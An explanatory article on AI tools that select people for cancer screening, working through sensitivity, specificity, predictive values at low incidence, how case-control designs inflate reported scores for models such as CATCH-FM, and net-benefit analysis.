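# AI tools that choose who is screened for cancer: sensitivity, specificity and the evidence needed before use

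## What is a cancer pre-screening tool, and how is it scored?

A cancer pre-screening tool is a model that selects which people a health system should offer a cancer screening test, such as a CT scan or a colonoscopy. It scores each person using data the health system already holds or the result of a cheap test. It flags people whose score passes a set level, and the health system then offers them the screening test. The tool does not find or diagnose cancer. Paul-Henry Koop of the Technical University of Dresden used the term in this sense in Europa Press' *Los modelos de aprendizaje automático podrían ayudar a identificar a personas* (2026). He said his group's models could serve as low-cost pre-screening tools for some cancers because they run on data that clinics collect anyway.

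### Where the tool sits

Screening means testing people who have no symptoms, in the hope of finding a cancer, or the abnormal tissue that comes before one, while treatment can still do more good. Early diagnosis is for people who already have symptoms. The test is often the same, and Oregon State University's *Screening and Diagnostic Testing* attributes the difference to context. For example, a CT scan is screening when the patient is a smoker who feels well, and diagnosis when the patient is coughing blood.

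*A short guide to cancer screening* (2022), from the World Health Organization's European office, describes screening as a pathway. A health authority first decides who is eligible and invites them. Staff carry out the test, refer everyone with an abnormal result for diagnosis, and treat those found to have cancer. Finally, the authority collects the outcomes, partly to learn which cancers the test missed. WHO warns that a programme works only if every step works.

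A pre-screening tool acts at the first step. A model assesses the whole population, either instead of or alongside a rule such as "everyone over 50", and flags a smaller group. Only that group goes on to the screening test. For pancreatic cancer, the remaining steps are roughly as follows. A flagged person has an MRI scan, a CT scan or an endoscopic ultrasound, in which a doctor passes an ultrasound probe down the throat to get close to the pancreas. If the images show a suspicious lesion, a biopsy follows. Surgery comes last, for patients whose tumour has not spread. Pesheva explains in *AI Predicts Future Pancreatic Cancer* that doctors hesitate to begin this process without a good reason, because the pancreas lies deep in the abdomen and inflames easily.

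The tool therefore changes only who is screened. If the scan cannot detect small tumours, or if earlier treatment does not lengthen lives, a more accurate tool will not help the people it flags.

### Why health systems want one

Few cancers have a screening programme. The US Preventive Services Task Force, an expert panel whose advice most American screening follows, recommends tests for four: breast, cervical, colorectal and lung cancer. Those four made up 29% of US cancer cases in 2017, according to *New Research Highlights Just One In Seven Diagnosed Cancers Found* (2022), an analysis by NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. Cancers with no recommended test made up 57% of diagnoses and 70% of cancer deaths. The remaining diagnoses were prostate cancer, which has a test that the panel does not broadly recommend.

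WHO recommends screening for even fewer cancers, only cervical, breast and colorectal. In 2022 it listed lung, liver, stomach, ovarian and prostate cancer as still being researched. It does not consider screening appropriate for oesophageal or bladder cancer, because it does not expect the benefits to exceed the harms. Some cancers therefore go unscreened because testing everybody would harm more people than it saved, rather than through neglect. A tool that picks out a smaller group with a higher rate of cancer might change that balance.

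Where programmes do exist, their entry rules are crude. American guidance recommends colorectal screening for adults aged 45 to 75, and lung screening for people aged 50 to 80 who have smoked the equivalent of a pack a day for 20 years (Emory, *Screening recommendations*). Park, Pang and colleagues (2026) object in *Toward Scalable Early Cancer Detection* that such criteria rest on age or a single risk factor, while a patient's record may hold many weaker signals that no rule uses.

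Many of these tools target pancreatic cancer because it shows the problem most clearly. In the United States, 37% of patients with a localised tumour survive five years, compared with 3% of those whose cancer has reached distant organs. Yet the Task Force does not recommend screening adults at average risk, citing the low incidence, the uncertain accuracy of the tests and the poor outlook even after diagnosis. Doctors offer regular scans mainly to people with an inherited risk, meaning several affected relatives or a known mutation. Shifa Umar of Baylor College of Medicine links 5% to 10% of pancreatic cancers to familial risk, in a lecture reported in the American Gastroenterological Association's *Targeted screening may catch pancreatic cancer early enough to improve survival*. Limor Appelbaum of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston says in Harvard's *AI model flags high-risk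 pancreatic cancer patients 18 months before diagnosis* that the people who qualify for screening account for about 10% of known cases.

That leaves about nine in ten cases outside the rules. Scanning all adults would reach them, but *PANCDetect* (2025), a paper on one of the newer models, notes that the cost and the demand on scanners make this impractical. It proposes starting with existing records instead.

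### What the tools read

The most common input is the health record, which contains the coded diagnoses, prescriptions, laboratory results and visits that a health system stores on each patient. Prism, a neural network that Appelbaum's group built with colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, scores a person's risk of pancreatic cancer from 87 features of the record. A new medicine or a small shift in a blood result means little alone, but the model is designed to find combinations that tended to come before a diagnosis in past patients.

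Other models process the record more like a language model processes text. Sun, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Electronic Health Record Foundation Models for Population Health Management*, turn each patient's history into a sequence of codes, one for each diagnosis, drug or procedure, with markers for the time between visits. They first train the model to predict the next code in millions of these sequences. Then they train it to predict, from up to five years of history, whether a person will develop a particular disease one year after a given visit. Scoring a patient takes a single prediction, so running the model over an entire population takes little compute.

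A second source is images that a hospital has already taken. PANDA, short for "pancreatic cancer detection with artificial intelligence", reads CT scans made without contrast dye, which doctors order for many reasons unrelated to the pancreas. The review *Factors Associated with Stage at Diagnosis in Pancreatic Cancer* (2026) lists PANDA among the main early-detection initiatives for the disease. *AI-Based Risk Scores From Screening Mammograms Predict Cancer Risk* (Gotkine and Sohrabi, 2026) describes models that score breast cancer risk from routine screening mammograms.

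Blood tests are the third type. The best known, Galleri, looks for DNA fragments with chemical marks typical of tumours and can pick up signs of many cancers at once. The cancer news site ecancer reported that in a randomised trial of Galleri, participants with a positive result went to a doctor for a diagnostic work-up. Galleri and PANDA are borderline cases because they look for a tumour that is already there, whereas a records model mostly estimates who is likely to have or develop one. Both count as pre-screening tools when the result decides only who has a further test.

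### Reading the scores off one table

Whatever the input, the tool's output is a number, and somebody has to choose the cut-off, the level at which a patient is flagged. ENDPAC, a simple example, is a score that Mayo Clinic researchers developed in 2018 for people who have just developed diabetes, which can be an early effect of pancreatic cancer. It combines age, change in blood glucose and weight loss. Patients who score above three are candidates for imaging, and the rest continue with routine follow-up. The neural networks use many more calculations to produce their number, but it is also compared with a cut-off.

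Suppose that a model scores 10,000 people for a common cancer. All the numbers here are invented. Of the 10,000, 200 have the cancer or will receive a diagnosis of it within the period the model covers, and 9,800 will not. With the cut-off at a certain level, the result looks like this:

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 120 | 980 | 1,100 |
| Not flagged | 80 | 8,820 | 8,900 |
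| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Two of the standard measures are calculated from the columns. Sensitivity is the share of people with the cancer whom the tool flags, here 120 of 200, or 60%. Specificity is the share of people without the cancer whom the tool leaves unflagged, here 8,820 of 9,800, or 90%. The other 10% are false alarms.

The other two measures are calculated across the rows. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who have the cancer, here 120 of 1,100, or about 11%. Negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of unflagged people who do not have it, here 8,820 of 8,900, or 99.1%.

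People often confuse the columns with the rows, and Trevethan (2017) describes how researchers and clinicians misstate these measures. In this example, a flagged person has an 11% chance of cancer, even though the tool's sensitivity is 60%. That chance would be lower for a rarer cancer, even if sensitivity and specificity stayed the same. The NPV of 99.1% is less reassuring than it looks. A tool that flagged nobody would have an NPV of 98%, because 9,800 of the 10,000 people do not have the cancer.

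If the cut-off is raised, the tool flags only people with higher scores. Suppose it now flags 70 of the people with cancer and 196 of those without. Specificity rises from 90% to 98%, false alarms fall from 980 to 196, and PPV rises from 11% to 26%. But the tool now misses 130 cancers instead of 80, so sensitivity drops from 60% to 35%. The model is no better or worse than before. The higher cut-off spares 784 people an unnecessary test but misses 50 more cancers, and lowering it again would reverse this trade-off.

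Sensitivity and specificity change with the cut-off, so researchers usually describe the model as a whole with one figure, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots sensitivity against the false alarm rate as the cut-off moves from one end of the scale to the other. The AUROC is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen person with cancer above a randomly chosen person without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

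The table allows a rough estimate of the AUROC. Matching each of the 200 people who have cancer to each of the 9,800 who don't gives 1.96 million pairs. In 54% of them (120 × 8,820), only the person with cancer is flagged, so the model has ranked the pair correctly. In 4% (80 × 980), only the person without cancer is flagged, so the ranking is wrong. In the remaining 42%, either both people are flagged or neither is, and the table doesn't show which of them scored higher. Counting half of those pairs as correct gives an AUROC of about 0.75.

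The AUROC averages over every possible cut-off, including ones that would flag half the population, which no health system would use. Two models with the same AUROC can perform quite differently at the strict cut-offs used in screening. For this reason, Sun and colleagues also report their model's sensitivity at 99% specificity.

Some studies instead report how strongly the flag concentrates the cancers. The standardised incidence ratio (SIR) is the number of cancers in the flagged group divided by the number expected in the same number of people of the same age and sex in the general population. If 30 cancers were expected among the 1,100 flagged people and 120 occurred, the SIR is 4. Park and colleagues use a simpler measure, lift, which divides the cancer rate among flagged people by the rate in everyone studied. In the table, that is 10.9% divided by 2%, or about 5.5. Lift is higher than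 the SIR in this example because the flagged people are older than average and lift isn't adjusted for age, so it includes the effect of picking out older people, which an age rule could also have done.

The measures so far depend only on the order in which the model ranks people, and would not change if it doubled every predicted risk. Calibration is how closely the predicted risks match the cancer rates later observed. If a model is well calibrated, about 30 of every 1,000 people with a predicted risk of 3% go on to have the cancer. Calibration matters most when the cut-off is a specific level of risk. In *Implementation of risk prediction models using electronic health data for early detection*, Wu, Luong and colleagues (2026) invited patients aged 50 to 84 whose predicted risk of pancreatic cancer within 18 months, based on their records, was at least 1%. If the model were badly calibrated,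 people with a predicted risk of 1% could have a true risk of 0.3%, and far too many people would be invited, or 3%, and far too few would be.

### Adding people to screening, or taking them out

Wu and colleagues offered imaging and a blood marker test to people not suspected of having pancreatic cancer. This is rule-in use, in which the tool selects people for screening who would not otherwise be offered it. In rule-out use, the tool removes or postpones screening, or an expert's reading of a scan, that people would otherwise get. For example, a clinic might lengthen the gap between mammograms for women with low scores, or let software clear the most normal-looking images without a radiologist.

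The tool in the table missed 80 people with cancer. In rule-in use, they are no worse off than they would have been without the tool, as long as neither they nor their doctors take the lack of a flag as reassurance and ignore symptoms. In rule-out use, they lose a test or a reading that might have found their cancer, so using the tool harms them.

The choice of cut-off depends on whether a tool is used to add people to screening or to remove them. Programmes that add people tend to set a high cut-off, to spare healthy people scans and biopsies, and track specificity and PPV. Programmes that remove people set a low one so that very few people with cancer score below it, and track sensitivity and the number of cancers among people the tool doesn't flag. One model can do both with two cut-offs, screening the highest scorers more and the lowest scorers less, but a good result at the upper cut-off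 doesn't show that the lower one is safe.

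## Why does a rare cancer demand specificity above 99%?

When a programme uses a tool to add people to screening, the cut-off it needs depends mostly on how rare the cancer is. Specificity is measured among people who do not have the cancer, and when a cancer is rare that is almost everyone. A specificity of 99% means a false alarm rate of 1%, or about 10,000 false alarms in a million people. If the incidence is 10 per 100,000 people a year, the tool should flag only 100 of that million.

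### PPV and NPV at low incidence

Suppose that a share *p* of a group has the cancer, or will receive a diagnosis of it within the period the tool covers. For a tool that looks one year ahead, *p* is the yearly incidence. The tool flags a fraction of these people equal to its sensitivity, so true alarms make up sensitivity × *p* of the group. Everyone else makes up 1 − *p*, and the tool wrongly flags a fraction of them equal to 1 − specificity. PPV is the true alarms divided by all the alarms:

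PPV = (sensitivity × *p*) ÷ [sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)]

The same steps for the people without a flag give:

NPV = (specificity × (1 − *p*)) ÷ [specificity × (1 − *p*) + (1 − sensitivity) × *p*]

Dividing true alarms by false alarms, instead of by all alarms, separates the part that depends on the group from the part that depends on the tool:

true alarms ÷ false alarms = [*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)] × [sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity)]

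The bracket with *p* in it is the odds of cancer before anyone runs the tool. The other bracket is the likelihood ratio. A flag multiplies a person's odds of having the cancer by that ratio, whatever the odds were to begin with. With a likelihood ratio of 100, odds of 1 to 10 become 10 to 1, so ten of every eleven flagged people have the cancer. Odds of 1 to 10,000 become 1 to 100, so only one in 101 flagged people has it.

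### CATCH-FM, in its test set and in a population

CATCH-FM, a cancer model from Carnegie Mellon University, shows how large the gap can be. *Intercept Cancer* (Sun, Yao and colleagues, 2025) presented it as a way to find people for further screening from their medical history alone. It was the forerunner of the same group's multi-disease records model.

Sun and colleagues used the records of over three million people, from 1996 to 2013, in Taiwan's national health insurance database, which covers more than 99% of the population. They trained networks of several sizes, the largest with 2.4 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), in the same two stages as the later model. The networks trained first on the histories in general, then on predicting diagnoses of pancreatic, liver and lung cancer a year ahead. They hid the year before diagnosis so that the model could not use the tests that led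 to it. General training mattered more than size. For pancreatic cancer, it raised the sensitivity of a 160-million-parameter version from 55.7% to 70.7%, and a model 15 times larger reached 73.7%.

The group used a case-control design for the test, comparing people who developed the cancer (the cases) with a matched sample of people who did not (the controls). The pancreatic test set had 1,201 cases and 30,382 controls, about 25 controls per case. No control had a diagnosis code between 140 and 239, the range that covers all tumours, including benign ones, in the classification these records use.

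The largest model had a sensitivity of 73.7% and a specificity of 99.2%. It produced about 885 true positives and 243 false positives, so its positive predictive value (PPV) in the test set was 885 out of 1,128, or 78%.

Among a million people with an incidence of 10 per 100,000 a year, roughly the rate for pancreatic cancer across all ages, a model with the same sensitivity and specificity would raise about 74 true alarms and 8,000 false ones. PPV drops to 0.9%, so about 109 of every 110 flagged people would go for a scan without having the cancer. The likelihood ratio is 92 in both calculations (73.7% divided by 0.8%). PPV differs only because the starting odds of cancer are 1 to 25 in the test set and about 1 to 10,000 in the population.

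A health system would probably score only older people, because just 5% of the 124,691 pancreatic cancers that US registries recorded between 2017 and 2021 were in people under 50. The counts by age in Sun and colleagues' Taiwanese data imply about 46 cases a year per 100,000 people over 50. At that rate, a million people over 50 would include 460 cases. The model would flag 339 of them, along with about 8,000 people without the cancer, giving a PPV of 4.1%.

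This is better, but it assumes that specificity is the same at all ages. When the group tested a 1-billion-parameter version, specificity was 99.7% at ages 20 to 40 but 94.8% at ages 60 to 80. At 94.8%, a million people without the cancer would receive about 52,000 false alarms. Sensitivity at ages 60 to 80 was a little higher, at 77.8%, but the likelihood ratio was still only 15. At 46 cases per 100,000, PPV would be 0.7%, lower than in the calculation for all ages. The true incidence between 60 and 80 is higher than the average for everyone over 50, but even at twice the rate PPV would be only 1.4%.

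A programme could set a stricter cut-off for older people. That would reduce false alarms but also lower sensitivity in the age group with the most cancers.

### How the choice of controls changes the scores

Researchers choose how many controls to include in a case-control study, and the PPV depends on that number. If Sun and colleagues had sampled 100 controls for each case instead of 25, the PPV would have fallen from 78% to about 48% with the same model. *Pancreatic cancer risk prediction using deep sequential modeling* (Zheng, 2025) describes a model built on US Veterans Affairs records with 19,426 cases and about 15.9 million controls, or about 818 controls for each case. The table shows the PPV and NPV that CATCH-FM's sensitivity and specificity would produce at each of these ratios.

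| Group | People without the cancer per case | PPV | NPV | NPV if nobody is flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CATCH-FM test set | 25 | 78% | 99.0% | 96.2% |
| Same mix as the Veterans Affairs data | 818 | 10% | 99.97% | 99.88% |
| People over 50, one year | 2,173 | 4.1% | 99.99% | 99.95% |
| All ages, one year | 9,999 | 0.9% | 99.997% | 99.99% |

Even the Veterans Affairs data have too high a proportion of cancer cases to represent yearly screening, because they pool cancers from many years and each round of a yearly programme includes only one year's cases. Sun and colleagues used a more realistic proportion in their later model, where people with liver cancer make up 0.64% of the cohort, compared with 3.7% of CATCH-FM's liver test set.

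The ratio of cases to controls in a test set also limits measures that seem independent of it, such as lift. Lift is the proportion of cases among the people flagged, divided by the proportion in the whole test set. Sun and colleagues report it as "relative risk". When they flagged the 0.1% of people with the highest predicted risk, the relative risk was 24.6 for pancreatic cancer, 24.9 for liver cancer and 35.74 for lung cancer. The lung test set had 868 cases among 31,021 people, or one in 35.74, so 35.74 was the highest value possible. The model reached it because all of the 31 or so people it flagged were cases. Twice as many controls would have nearly doubled this maximum, so a relative risk of 36 from this study cannot be compared with one of 60 from a study with more controls.

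These distortions are easy to correct by calculating the PPV for a real population from the sensitivity, specificity and incidence, as above. The choice of controls is harder to correct for, because it affects specificity itself.

The overall specificity is high partly because few of the controls are old. Despite the matching, people over 60 make up 52% of the pancreatic cases and only 8% of the controls. Young people rarely have the long record of illness that raises a score, so the model flags very few of them. According to the group's age breakdown, the 8% of controls over 60 account for more than half of all false alarms. False alarms were also more common among people with many medical visits. Specificity was 99.4% among people with fewer than 100 recorded visits and 93.3% among those with 300 or more, and nine in ten controls had fewer than 100. A programme for people over 50 would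 include far more old and frequently ill people than this test set, so the model's specificity would probably be lower.

Requiring controls to have no tumour codes also inflates specificity. It leaves out of the test set people who are part of any real population, such as breast cancer survivors and people with bowel polyps or benign growths. They have more tests, specialist visits and tumour-related codes than average, so they are the healthy people a cancer model is most likely to flag by mistake. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one person in ten has such a code and that the model wrongly flags 5% of them. Including them would raise the overall false alarm rate from 0.8% to 1.2% and lower the PPV for people over 50 from 4.1% to 2.7%.

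The same rule makes some cases too easy to identify. Cases could have had an earlier tumour of another kind but controls could not, so any old tumour code in these data marks a person as a case. A model can learn this shortcut, but it would fail in ordinary use, where most people with an old tumour code do not have pancreatic cancer.

Sun and colleagues found that the model's sensitivity was 73.7% among all cases but 57.6% among people whose pancreatic cancer was their first cancer. When they trained the model on first cancers alone, sensitivity was 53.4%. These lower figures are more useful for judging a pre-screening tool, because doctors are already watching many people who have had cancer. In a million people with 10 cases per 100,000, a sensitivity of 57.6% at 99% specificity gives 58 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones, a PPV of just under 0.6%.

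The group also compared matched controls with controls chosen at random, using the 160-million-parameter version. For pancreatic cancer, a model trained on matched controls kept a specificity of 99.0% when tested on random ones. For liver cancer, specificity fell from 99.3% to 98.2%, which more than doubled the rate of false alarms. The group held the share of cases fixed, so this experiment gives no information about PPV.

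### Why a 99% NPV says so little

Sun and colleagues also reported an NPV of 99% for CATCH-FM. They calculated it from the share of cases in their own test set, and it is correct for that set. The model leaves about 30,455 people unflagged, and 316 of them are cases, so 99.0% of the unflagged people do not have the cancer.

As in the invented example earlier, a tool that flagged nobody would have almost as high an NPV. It would be 96.2% in the same test set, because 30,382 of the 31,583 people are controls, and 99.99% in the population with 10 cases per 100,000.

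CATCH-FM does better than that, but the difference is hard to see in percentages. In the population, it misses about 26 cases, about a quarter of the total, among the 992,000 people it doesn't flag. Their risk of having the cancer is roughly 1 in 38,000, about four times lower than the average of 1 in 10,000, but that average is already tiny.

Sun and colleagues no longer mention negative predictive value in the September 2025 revision of their abstract. They lead with a sensitivity of 50% for first cancers at 99% specificity, which gives a much better picture of how the model would perform in its likely use.

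### Mistaking sensitivity for PPV

Positive predictive value (PPV) and sensitivity are easy to confuse, as news coverage of CATCH-FM shows. Axios' *Carnegie Mellon's machine minds may outsmart cancer* first reports that the developers found that 50% to 70% of the patients whom the model identified as high risk for lung, liver or pancreatic cancer later received that diagnosis. That would be a PPV of 50% to 70%. The next bullet point instead presents the same numbers as sensitivity, which matches the published results. Among people who later fell ill, the model had flagged about half of those with no earlier cancer and 70% of those who had previously had some other cancer.

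The first version cannot be right. The model flags about 8,000 of the million people above, and if half of them developed pancreatic cancer, there would be 4,000 cases in a year instead of 100.

In *Predicting cancer* in the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette, Mamula reported the result as a "prediction accuracy rate of 50%". In statistics, accuracy is the share of all people whom a tool classifies correctly, so a tool that flagged nobody would be 99.99% accurate here. Mamula also described the 70% as the accuracy for a "return bout" of cancer, although Axios specified that these people's earlier cancers were not of the three types the model predicts.

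Chenyan Xiong, who led the research, co-founded Xlue, the company that now develops CATCH-FM. Hospitals that are considering such a tool will see figures like these. A manager who read that half of flagged patients develop cancer might plan for half of the scans to find it, but at the calculated PPV fewer than one in a hundred would.

### Solving for the specificity

The PPV formula also works in reverse. If a programme decides the lowest PPV it will accept, and knows the sensitivity and the incidence, it can calculate the highest false alarm rate it can afford:

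false alarm rate = sensitivity × [*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV) ÷ PPV]

If a cancer has 10 cases per 100,000 people a year, a tool with 60% sensitivity finds 60 of the 100 cases in a million people. To reach a PPV of 1%, it can raise at most 99 false alarms per cancer found, or 5,940 in total. That is 0.59% of the 999,900 people without the cancer, so specificity must be at least 99.4%. To reach a PPV of 5%, it can raise only 19 false alarms per cancer found, or 1,140 in total, so specificity must be at least 99.9%. The table repeats the calculation for people over 50 and for a much more common cancer, with an illustrative 200 cases per 100,000 a year.

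| Cases per 100,000 a year | Specificity for a PPV of 1% | For a PPV of 5% | For a PPV of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.4% | 99.89% | 99.95% |
| 46 | 97.3% | 99.5% | 99.75% |
| 200 | 88.1% | 97.7% | 98.9% |

For the more common cancer, a specificity of 98% is enough for a PPV of 5%. At 10 cases per 100,000, the same specificity would give a PPV of 0.3%. The right target PPV depends on how much harm a false alarm does compared with a missed cancer, but for a rare cancer, any target of 1% or more requires a specificity above 99%.

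A more sensitive model would not solve this. If CATCH-FM found every case at its present specificity, its PPV in the general population would rise only from 0.9% to 1.2%, because there are only 100 cases to find. Reducing false alarms raises the PPV much more. At a stricter cut-off, CATCH-FM had a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 99.9% in Sun and colleagues' tests. This lowers sensitivity by about 14 percentage points but removes seven in eight of the false alarms, raising the PPV in the general population from 0.9% to 5.7%.

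This result appears to meet the 5% target, but it is fragile for two reasons. A false alarm rate of 0.1% among some 30,000 controls means about 30 people. Chance alone could easily have made that 20 or 40, which would put the PPV at about 8% or 4%. The missing cancer survivors could also change the result. If they made up 2% of the population and the model wrongly flagged 5% of them, they would add 0.1 points to the false alarm rate, doubling it and lowering the PPV to about 3%. The stricter the cut-off, the more the result depends on small, unusual groups that a case-control study may leave out.

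### False alarms over ten years

The calculations so far cover a single round. Scoring patients with a records model costs almost nothing, and their records change, so a health system would probably run the model again every year.

If a tool with a 1% false alarm rate and 60% sensitivity screened the same million people once a year for ten years, and the false alarms fell at random each year, a healthy person's chance of avoiding them all would be 0.99^10, or 90.4%. About 96,000 healthy people (9.6%) would have at least one false alarm. About 1,000 people would develop the cancer in those ten years and the tool would flag 600 of them, so about 160 people would have a false alarm for every cancer found.

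In practice, the same people would tend to get false alarms repeatedly. CATCH-FM uses up to five years of history, so two scores a year apart share most of their input, and someone with diabetes, weight loss and a long list of prescriptions is likely to score high again. In the extreme case, the model would flag the same 1% every year for ten years, and only 10,000 people would have false alarms, but each would have ten. The total number of false alarms is about 100,000 either way, and the number of people affected lies somewhere between 10,000 and the 96,000 expected if false alarms were random.

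A programme could skip repeat scans for people whose last scan was clear. This would save scans mainly where the tool keeps flagging the same people. But someone with a clear scan in the first year may still develop a tumour in the fourth, so the programme would have to decide how long to rely on a clear scan.

With a specificity of 99.9%, at most 1% of healthy people would have a false alarm in ten years. With the 94.8% that CATCH-FM's smaller version had at ages 60 to 80, up to 41% could have one.

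## How is a missed cancer weighed against a false alarm?

A programme can use the PPV formula to calculate the specificity it needs only after someone has decided how many false alarms are acceptable for each cancer found. That decision depends on what happens to people after a missed cancer and after a false alarm.

### What each error costs

Most of the harm of a false alarm from a pre-screening tool comes from the test that follows. If a records model wrongly flags someone for pancreatic cancer, that person has an MRI scan or an endoscopic ultrasound. Usually the result is clear, and the person has only lost some time and perhaps worried while waiting. Sometimes the scan shows something ambiguous, such as a cyst, and more scans or a biopsy follow. It can also find a cancer that would never have caused harm (overdiagnosis). Occasionally an unexpected finding is useful. The review *Optimal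 upper gastrointestinal surveillance strategies for gastric, small bowel and pancreatic cancer* notes that pancreatic scans may also detect cancers of the nearby bile duct, which could benefit from early detection.

Physical complications are the easiest harm of a false alarm to count. Boone, Mallett and colleagues (2013), in *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis*, told the people they surveyed that colonoscopy, the test that follows a false alarm on a bowel scan, perforates the bowel in about 1 in 500 people. Anxiety and lost capacity are harder to measure, although capacity often decides whether a programme can run. More than a million Americans learn each year that they have diabetes, according to Osom, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *Developing Performance-Guaranteed Biomarker Combination Rules with Integrated External Information under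 Practical Constraint*. Scanning them would leave less scanner time for patients who already have symptoms.

More checking does not always find more cancer. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* (Pham, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial of 315 adults at high risk of melanoma. Body photography and specialist review every six months cost more than usual care and led to more biopsies and excisions, but found a similar number of malignant tumours over two years.

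Missing a cancer delays its diagnosis. *Risk-based innovations in cancer screening and diagnosis* (Dennison, Morris and colleagues, 2025) cites figures showing that 92% of people with bowel cancer survive at least five years if doctors find it at stage 1, against 10% at stage 4. This 82-point gap is a generous upper limit on how much a miss reduces survival, because doctors still find some missed tumours at an early stage, and some tumours would have killed the patient whenever doctors found them.

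The other harm is false reassurance, where someone with a negative result ignores symptoms. This is a particular concern with tests that people know they have taken. *Performance and safety of a multi-cancer early detection test* reports on PATHFINDER 2, a study of the Galleri blood test. Of 32,007 people followed for a year, 287 had a positive result, of whom 173 had cancer and only 114 did not. But sensitivity was 39.3%, so about 270 people had a negative result and were then diagnosed with cancer within twelve months. A records model can largely avoid this harm because it runs in the background and nobody needs to contact the people it doesn't flag.

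The harm from a missed cancer also depends on how a programme uses the tool. When the tool adds people to screening, a person it misses still gets usual care. When it removes or postpones screening, a person it misses goes without a test that might have found the cancer, so the same number of misses does more harm.

### Threshold probability and net benefit

A programme needs a common unit to compare the two errors. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, derive one from the threshold probability, the lowest risk of cancer at which the next test is worth having. Suppose a doctor would do a prostate biopsy at a risk of 10% but not below it. Among patients at that threshold, ten biopsies find one cancer, so the doctor accepts nine needless biopsies to find it and is treating a missed cancer as nine times as bad as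 a needless biopsy. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* gives a ratio of four for a threshold of 20%.

If the threshold probability is *t*, each false alarm therefore cancels out *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) of a found cancer. Net benefit is what remains of the true alarms after this deduction, among *n* people:

net benefit = (true alarms ÷ *n*) − (false alarms ÷ *n*) × [*t* ÷ (1 − *t*)]

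Net benefit is measured in cancers found, so a net benefit of 0.07 is equivalent to finding seven cancers in every 100 people with no false alarms.

The threshold depends on the decision, not on the tool. Vickers and colleagues would accept a lower threshold for a skin biopsy than for a prostate biopsy, which is painful and can cause sepsis. The threshold also depends on how well treatment works. They give the example of a drug that cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth and causes an equally serious side effect in 1% of people. Only patients whose risk of a heart attack is above 10% benefit overall, because at 10% the drug prevents heart attacks in 1% of patients, the same share that it harms. If the drug cut the risk by a fifth, the threshold would be 5%. By the same reasoning, if early surgery for a cancer brings little benefit, the threshold for scanning people should be high, however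 deadly the cancer is.

In this example, a tool adds people to screening for pancreatic cancer, which 30 of 100,000 people will get within the year. The tool has a sensitivity of 35.9% and a specificity of 95.3%, as Prism, the neural network from Appelbaum's group, had at one of its cut-offs. It flags about 11 of the 30 people who will get cancer and about 4,700 of the other 99,970, or 436 false alarms for each cancer found. The table compares the net benefit per 100,000 people of using the tool and of scanning everybody at several thresholds. Scanning nobody always has a net benefit of zero.

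| Threshold probability | False alarms one found cancer is worth | Net benefit of the tool | Net benefit of scanning everybody |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 4,999 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| 0.05% | 1,999 | 8.4 | −20 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 6.1 | −70 |
| 0.2% | 499 | 1.4 | −170 |
| 0.5% | 199 | −12.8 | −472 |
| 1% | 99 | −36.7 | −980 |

At a threshold of 0.2%, finding one cancer is worth 499 false alarms. The tool raises 436 for each cancer it finds, so it comes out slightly ahead. It finds 11 cancers, but once false alarms are counted, the gain is equivalent to finding 1.4 cancers with no false alarms. At 1%, finding one cancer is worth only 99 false alarms, and using the tool is much worse than doing nothing.

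Plotting these columns against the threshold gives a decision curve. The best strategy has the highest line across the range of thresholds that reasonable people might hold. In this example the tool is best between about 0.02% and 0.23%. Scanning everybody is better below that range, and scanning nobody is better above it. Whether the tool is worth using depends on which thresholds are reasonable. Osom and colleagues suggest that finding one cancer in every 20 to 100 people scanned (1% to 5%) is realistic for follow-up of pancreatic cancer with CT or MRI. At the cut-off used here, the tool finds one in 437 (0.23%).

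That rules out the cut-off, but not necessarily the model. The table keeps the cut-off fixed while the threshold changes, whereas a programme with a threshold of 1% would flag only people whose predicted risk was at least 1%. If the model were well calibrated, the cancer rate in that smaller group would be at least 1%, and net benefit could not be negative. Net benefit can be negative if the model is poorly calibrated. Vickers and colleagues describe a model that divides every risk by ten, so that a man with a 40% risk of prostate cancer is told his risk is 4% and refuses a biopsy.

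Net benefit also depends on how common the cancer is, so a case-control sample can easily inflate it. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* gives a corrected formula for such samples. For example, CATCH-FM's PPV for pancreatic cancer was 78% in the test set, so its net benefit there is positive at any threshold below 78%. In a population with 10 cases per 100,000, its PPV falls to 0.9%, and its net benefit at a threshold of 1% is about −7 per million.

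Collecting the data a tool needs can also do harm. Vickers and colleagues account for this by asking how many people a doctor would be willing to test to find one case if the test were perfect, then subtracting one divided by that number from the tool's net benefit. The deduction is close to zero for a model that reads existing records and would be larger for one that needs a blood test.

### How good does a tool have to be?

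Developers need a performance target before they have a tool to evaluate. *Early-Phase Studies of Biomarkers* (Pepe, Bossuyt and colleagues, 2016) describes a way to calculate one from the trade-off between missed cancers and false alarms. *Target Performance for Early Phase Biomarker Research* (Kerr, 2021), a set of teaching slides from the University of Washington, derives the method step by step.

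Let *B* be the benefit of the next test to a person who has the cancer, *C* its cost to a person who does not, and *p* the share of people with the cancer. The total benefit is *p* × sensitivity × *B*. The total cost is (1 − *p*) × false alarm rate × *C*. The tool does more good than harm if the benefit is larger, and rearranging gives the rule:

sensitivity ÷ false alarm rate > [(1 − *p*) ÷ *p*] × (*C* ÷ *B*)

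The left side is the likelihood ratio. On the right, *C* ÷ *B* is hard to state directly, so Kerr suggests asking how many people without the cancer the programme would be willing to test to help one person with it. If the answer is 250, *C* ÷ *B* is 1 ÷ 250. The programme could instead be asked for its threshold probability, *t*, because *C* ÷ *B* equals *t* ÷ (1 − *t*).

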